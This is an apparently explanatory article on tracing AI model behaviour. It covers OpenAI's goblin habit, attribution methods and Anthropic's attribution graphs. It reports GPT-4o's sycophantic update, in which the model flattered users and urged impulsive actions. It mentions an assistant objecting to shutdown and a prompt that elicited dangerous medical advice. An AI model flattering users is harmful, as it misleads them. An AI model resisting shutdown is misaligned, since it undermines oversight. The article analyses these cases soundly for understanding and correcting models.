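The investigation does not explain why the creatures were goblins. A reward can only strengthen something that a model already writes occasionally, and there are signs that ChatGPT already mentioned such creatures. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a language blogger's search of old chats, reports "gremlin" in November 2024, from GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025. Both dates are well before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says the pattern may have started earlier than it first noticed. The blogger guesses that the words came from text on Tumblr, where users call themselves goblins and gremlins. If so, the model learned the word from internet culture and the reward made it more frequent, which is compatible with the clustering under Nerdy.

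OpenAI also did not report how much each cause contributed. andreea's blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* notes that the company gave no absolute rates, margins of error, or breakdown of the effect between the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data. Newswav's *ChatGPT is obsessed with goblins and it could be a problem* puts the increase in goblin mentions within Nerdy at nearly 4,000% by GPT-5.4, but this too is a relative figure. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

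People outside OpenAI had little chance of finding the cause. LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, confirmed that creature words had become more common across GPT models. But the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an hour of direct questions that mostly failed to produce any mention of goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The post treated this as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. The questions probably didn't resemble the ones that triggered the habit, which showed up in metaphors during casual conversation. Ten runs are also few, since a model that mentions goblins in 2% of its answers would produce none in ten about 82% of the time.

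OpenAI had the advantage that "goblin" is an easy word to search for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most side effects of a reward will be harder to notice, such as a shift in how often a model uses a tool or how confident it sounds. It concludes that rewards probably affect behavior in other contexts much more often than anyone detects. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the claim is plausible because a company can count only the habits it thinks to look for.

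### The flattering GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had missed a more serious habit. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

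Developers usually combine several reward signals, so a new one can change the outcome simply by reducing the influence of the others. The table shows this with invented scores for two answers to a user with a bad business plan.

| Answer | Main reward | User feedback | Total with feedback at 10% | Total with feedback at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

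Training would favour the candid answer with the lower weight and the flattering one with the higher weight, although neither reward has changed its scores. OpenAI published no weights, but it believes the update had a similar effect by weakening the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

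OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

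The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI had also promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, after relying too much on short-term feedback.

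The explanation for the sycophancy is less certain than the one for the goblins. The rollback confirmed that something in the update was responsible, but OpenAI described its account of which changes contributed as an early assessment and published no tests of the individual changes. OpenAI could still fix the problem within days because it had a recent version without the sycophancy. The mentions of goblins had built up over several models, so OpenAI had to find the reward behind them before it could train a model without the habit.

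### Estimating the influence of a training example

In both cases, OpenAI looked for a cause among its reward signals. Training data can also be the cause. For example, malformed data led Claude to switch languages, as a later section explains. To find out which examples led to an output, researchers use training data attribution.

Influence functions are a widely studied way to estimate the effect of removing one example without retraining the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training example $z$ for an output $z'$ as

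$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Here the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the rate at which the loss $L$ changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive score is a prediction that removing the example would make the output less probable.

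A model with two parameters shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the output's gradient is (2, 1), example A's is (3, 0) and example B's is (0, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3. Now suppose the rest of the data constrain the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second, so that the Hessian has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each product by the matching diagonal entry lowers A's score to 0.6 and leaves B's at 3. A's score falls because removing A would barely move the first parameter, which many other examples also determine.

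The full Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Researchers also need a gradient for every training example they consider. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the calculation feasible at that size. They used a method called EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian with much smaller matrices, and they reused each training example's gradient for dozens of outputs. They still included only the parameters in the MLP layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

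One case in the study was an AI assistant that objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely and asks the crew why they must leave. This suggests that the larger model drew on stories with a similar theme. Influence was also spread over many texts, which is evidence against the idea that models usually copy from a few. But the influence scores fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order, so even large models generalised less flexibly than the Hal example might suggest.

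These scores describe the effect of small adjustments around the finished model, which can differ greatly from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues also studied only pretraining. Their method would not have found the Nerdy reward, which acted on answers the model wrote later, during reinforcement learning.

### Searching for matching text

An approach that needs less computation is to search the training data for the words of the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

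The system is fast because it sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a phrase, it looks up where the phrase would fall in that order and checks the entries on either side. It keeps the matches made of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten passages for each and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. In one test, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, and the system found a step of OLMo's calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data.

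A match shows that the passage was in the model's training data but not that the output depended on it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. The search also misses sources that the model has reworded. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables made the search ineffective on longer pieces of code, because each new name interrupted the match. OpenAI's search for "goblin" in its fine-tuning data likewise found the word quickly but could not show which examples had influenced the model.

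### How well attribution works

In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores against known causes. They trained one small model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any of the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

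Results depended heavily on what the researchers were looking for. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", influence functions reached at most 30%, whereas BM25 scored 100%. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35%, but BM25 did worse.

These figures may understate how useful the scores are, because a sentence can help a model learn a pattern without containing it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might teach a model something about "the boy hurt himself". Models also seem to learn facts from scattered evidence. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two elements, such as Paris without France. When the researchers removed the sentences that seemed to support facts, accuracy on well-documented facts fell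 only from 20.5% to 17.3%. There may be no single document that taught a model a given fact.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, which it could have learned only from the researchers' documents. Repetition made attribution harder. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%, and the share recovered by another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

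Part of the trouble was that standard methods average over a whole document when only a few of its words carry the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If a model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the second loss is the negative logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient under the usual loss, even if it is the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers checked the scores by retraining.

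An explanation of one output may miss the cause of a general habit. If an answer about tax mentions goblins, for instance, the training examples that influenced it most might just be about tax. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead measures the effect of training data on a chosen behaviour or concept inside the model, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that this recovers the relevant trait more directly. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their loss changes.

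Different methods can identify different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a party to a dispute over training data could try several methods and present the one that suits its case. High scores also don't guarantee that deleting the examples will change the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. A developer trying to remove a habit can use the scores to choose what to delete, but then has to retrain the model and count how often the habit still appears.

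## How a model answers a two-step geography question

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal without examining what ChatGPT computed when it wrote the word. Finding that out requires looking at a model's activations. In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a detailed attempt to do this, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They began with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

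The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is "Austin" either way, but a model that identifies the state first should also answer correctly for a Texan town that the training text never mentioned alongside Austin.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a map of how the features active on this prompt influenced one another and the output. After they grouped similar features, the main route looked like this:

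1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals, labelled "say a capital".
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin".

The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

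Because the graph describes a simplified copy of the model, the researchers checked it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

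To try to change the answer, they first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this.

Swaps with other places changed the answer too, but places that weren't US states needed a stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit, the set of connected features that produces the answer. Swaps that need a stronger push are also weaker evidence, since the push might work through connections that are normally inactive.

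### Finding features with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so researchers usually train a second network to find features. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations $x$, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

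ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations. In a common version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

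Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and $b$ is zero. Two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild $x$ exactly with activations of 3 and 4. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, with an activation of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If that pattern is common in text about Texas, the network may learn a Texas feature. Nobody specifies this feature in advance, and researchers name it afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most.

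A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the next layer uses them. Each feature usually spreads over many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function, so it is hard to isolate how one feature affects another through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. It uses a wider layer in which only a few features are active at once.

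Anthropic used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the features $a$ at layer $\ell$, and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}$, as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

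Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, and JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The training objective again combines reconstruction with sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Each activation is multiplied by the size of what the feature writes, so the network can't avoid the penalty by combining tiny activations with huge outputs. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

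### Drawing the graph

Ameisen and colleagues put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and call the result a replacement model. It is only a rough copy of the original model, so they make three adjustments for each prompt they study. At every layer, they add an error term, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, at their values in the original model. They also fix the amounts by which the model rescales its activations.

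The adjusted model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is true by construction and isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The advantage is that every influence of one feature on another is now linear, so the influences add up. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

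In this formula, $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}$ is what the source writes at each layer, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a signal travels from the source to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

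To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that in a graph with three features, "Texas" has an activation of 4 and "say a capital" has an activation of 3.

| From | To | Calculation | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | say Austin | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| say a capital | say Austin | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| error term | say Austin | | 0.8 |
| say Austin | logit of "Austin" | 4 × 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Texas | logit of "Austin" | 4 × 0.15 | 0.6 |
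| say a capital | logit of "Austin" | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
| the word "Dallas" | logit of "Austin" | | 0.7 |

The input to "say Austin" is 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.0. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 4.0. The four edges into the logit also add up to 4.0.

The graph predicts the effect of switching off "Texas". The input to "say Austin" falls to 2.0, so that feature's contribution to the logit falls from 2.4 to 1.2. The direct edge from "Texas" disappears too, and the logit drops from 4.0 to 2.2. Switching off "say a capital" as well would reduce the input to "say Austin" to 0.8, below its threshold. The feature would turn off and the logit would fall to 0.7, whereas adding up the lost edges would have predicted 1.18.

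Real graphs are far too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune them. They first turn the edges into each node into shares, ignoring minus signs. In the example, "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the logit, and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin". "Texas" therefore has an influence of 30% by that route plus 15% directly, or 45% in total. With all the shares in a matrix $N$, the influence over paths of every length is

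$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The program then removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

The last step is to group features by hand. One of the Texas features responded mainly to law and government in Texas, which doesn't matter for this prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues put it with the other Texas features. Grouping is necessary because transcoders often split a concept into narrow features. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping leaves room for judgement, but the researchers chose their groups before seeing the results of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit them.

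### Testing the graph, and activation patching

Before they had transcoders, researchers tested causes inside models by copying activations from one prompt's run into another's, as in the earlier example of "report" and "reports". This is called activation patching. With the Dallas and Oakland prompts, let $d$ be the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". The effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Dallas}}}{d_{\text{Oakland}} - d_{\text{Dallas}}}$$

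If $d$ is −4 on the Dallas prompt, +4 on the Oakland prompt and +2 after patching, the effect is 0.75. The copied activations then account for most of the difference between the two answers.

Patching can locate information in a model without identifying what that information is. A patch at the word "Dallas" in an early layer replaces one city with the other, which would change the answer whether or not the model works out the state first. A patch just before the output may copy the finished answer. A patch in between could carry the state, but it also copies everything else at that point. Swapping the Texas features for the California ones is more selective, provided the researchers have labelled them correctly.

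Patching also requires a separate run for every component. The open model Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token, so testing them one at a time on a ten-token prompt would take over four million runs. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, and researchers then test only the most promising components by intervention.

Anthropic's interventions also have weaknesses. The researchers hold the changed values fixed over a range of layers and let the model continue from there. Within that range, the direct effects match the graph automatically, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed, although changing the features would normally change attention too.

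More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the adjusted copy and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged increasingly over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about a broad step such as "Texas" than about the exact effect of one feature on another many layers away.

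### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those, the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the problem is that the transcoder is a poor copy. Its normalised reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested how often a replacement model predicted the same next token as the original, without the adjustments that force them to agree. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model did so on 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

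Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as error terms, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. In the small example above, 88% of the influence on the answer starts in the words of the prompt and 12% starts in an error term. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% started in the words, compared with 37% on the same prompt with ordinary transcoders, which write to a single layer. The problem of error terms is worse with unusual text. When Claude refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

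Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on option B, which is true but useless because it doesn't show why the model attended to that option instead of the others. The researchers found features that seem to mark correct options, but only through a separate investigation. The Dallas prompt works so well as an example partly because its interesting steps happen in the MLPs. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them.

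Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. But modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

### Automating the work

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models whose parameters are public. A later review, published by several research groups on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, lists versions for small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Researchers have since tried to replace the human labour with language models.

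In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group the features in graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. GPT-5 mini first described each feature from five passages that strongly activated it and from the tokens it promoted or suppressed. It then proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or dropped groups in a final pass.

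They tested this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Switching off the middle-step group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Both effects held even on questions the model had got wrong.

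Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours. The program did it for about 60 cents on denser graphs and about five cents on heavily pruned ones, or around $50 per 1,000. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had GPT-5.4 pick the ten most interesting for human review. Two of the ten were worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active as the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", before any mention of water. It went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The program's labels were too coarse for arithmetic, where the useful distinctions between features are much finer.

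Another approach is to group features by what they do instead of by the text that activates them. The pipeline in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each input word contributes to a feature and how much the feature contributes to each possible next token, then groups features with similar profiles. One language model writes labels for each group, and another tries to predict the measurements from the label alone. On the capitals task, human and machine labels were about equally good for predicting the input measurements (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but machine labels were better for predicting the output measurements (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the machine labels, because the pipeline keeps the best-scoring of several labels for each group.

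### Circuits made of neurons

The same team has also questioned whether researchers need a learned dictionary of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the raw MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. This avoids training a transcoder, and it leaves no reconstruction error because the neurons belong to the original model.

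To measure how complete a circuit is, they set everything outside it to its average activation and see how much of the behaviour remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every component is at its average. If $m$ is 3.0 for the full model, 2.7 for the circuit alone and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. In the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, a circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness of nearly 1. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the values before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

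For the Dallas question, the program found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling each group's activations changed the model's top answer as expected, except for "state", where the top answer stayed the same. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

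The researchers knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than the rescaling results. It is still unclear whether neurons are generally as good as transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features clearly better, but Arora and colleagues object that this comparison kept only strongly active neurons and did not trace them by the same method as the features.

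### When several circuits fit

A deeper objection is that a graph may be only one of many explanations that pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this with networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

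Méloux and colleagues found many parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly by themselves, and several valid interpretations of the same part. They also searched the network for places where either of two candidate algorithms might be at work, and each algorithm fitted perfectly in more than one place. In these tests, changing the neurons that supposedly held an intermediate value changed the output exactly as expected under that algorithm. An explanation that passes an intervention test is therefore not guaranteed to be the only one that fits.

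Training a transcoder can also favour one explanation over another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a toy model with known workings in which the transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. The resulting graph matched the model's behaviour but did not show the steps the model actually took, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar when studying a question about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark. Ordinary transcoders showed seven successive "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer.

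This bias would make a two-step computation look more like a shortcut. In the Dallas case, it therefore gives more reason to doubt the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" than the "Texas" step, which appeared despite the bias.

Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers could answer the objection pragmatically, by dropping the demand for a unique explanation and requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or allow people to change it. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, an operator loses nothing by choosing either.

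Researchers also have more ways to distinguish between explanations of a language model than of the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs. If Claude identifies the state before naming its capital, replacing the state with California inside the model should change the answer to "Sacramento". Researchers also found the same group of steps in a different model, using different building blocks. The claim that these models use the state as an intermediate step is therefore much safer than the claim that a particular set of features is the circuit.

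Another case from Lindsey and colleagues led to an even more specific prediction. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. If Claude chose the rhyme at the line break, changing those features should have an effect only there. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Claude end the second line with "habit", and changes at other tokens had no effect. But the researchers found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined.

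### What an operator can do with a graph

An operator can use a graph to find which step of an answer went wrong. Suppose an assistant says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Oklahoma City. If the graph shows "Oklahoma" features where "Texas" should be, the model has put Dallas in the wrong state, and adding the state to the prompt may help. If the "Texas" features are active but the model still gives the wrong capital, the second step failed, and naming the state probably won't help much. The operator can test the diagnosis by changing the suspected features and asking about other cities. In Patel and colleagues' tests, strengthening the middle step made the right answer more probable on questions the model had got wrong, which suggests that a weak middle step contributed to the errors.

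Drawing a graph requires access to the model's internals, so a business that uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet would have to rely on the developer to draw one.

Graphs can also help with harmful answers. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues traced a prompt that got Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice and found groups of neurons that affected whether it did so. But the most influential nodes in a graph don't necessarily make good controls. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the top three to ten nodes from a graph of Gemma-2-2B, and the original output survived slight changes to the prompt in only 31% to 50% of cases. When they instead chose small sets of neurons by directly testing whether the output survived, it did so in about 92% of cases. They set these neurons to several times their highest recorded activation, so the neurons can force an output but may not be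 what normally produces it.

Anthropic's researchers draw graphs fairly late in an investigation. The company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) says they usually start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important features that were active in it. They can then use those features to monitor other conversations or draw a graph to learn more about the behaviour. The search is still unwieldy, because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or individual words.

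One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before looking for features. If 100 features are active at each token, a 500-token answer gives 50,000 activations, but its average gives only 100. In Anthropic's tests on a small open model, a language model judge rated the averaged features better as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because averaging loses the exact wording.

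A graph is much less useful for showing that a model is safe to release. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss an important piece of harmful reasoning, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly lower an operator's estimate of the danger. The Dallas investigation was easier because the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for and had a prompt that would reveal it.

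## Why models invent facts, and how this can be detected as they write

Claude 3.5 Haiku could name the capital of the state containing Dallas because it had learned the relevant facts. When a model lacks a fact, it may write a plausible false one instead, which researchers call a hallucination. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 950 difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding. Except on the coding questions, the researchers told models to cite sources and checked whether those sources supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60% without web search and 30% with it. Searching removed most of the false references but a smaller share of the false claims about real ones. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions with reasoning enabled, searching cut faulty references from 28% of claims to 6%, but unsupported content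 only from 74% to 52%.

### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out when Claude declines to answer. Their example was Michael Batkin, a name Claude had no information about. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, its answer was an apology for having no record of such a sports figure.

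The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any chat switch this group on, so Claude declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified".

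This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. Activating them in the Batson prompt made Claude invent a paper, and suppressing them strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt made it decline.

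Even weak activity can be enough to switch off the "can't answer" features. Suppose the chat format adds 3 to these features and Jordan's name subtracts 5. A less familiar name, such as Karpathy's, still switches them off if it subtracts 3.5, although the model may have learned little beyond the name. Once the model starts to answer, it writes something that fits, in this case a well-known paper from Karpathy's field.

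The explanation is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get these effects, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. Other parts of the model must also affect the decision.

### Evidence from other models

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in open models, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the activations that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. They trained the autoencoders on a model without chat training, but changing these directions in the chat version also affected whether it refused to answer. Chat training had apparently reused a mechanism from pretraining. The directions also disrupted the attention components that normally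 carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt.

If partial familiarity causes invention, models should invent details more often about obscure real things than about things that don't exist. Fan and colleagues found this pattern with artworks and research papers. Models often declined to answer when a title was made up, but tended to invent details about works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The researchers suggest that obscure works leave some trace in the training data. They did not examine the models' activations, so their results support the familiar-name account only indirectly.

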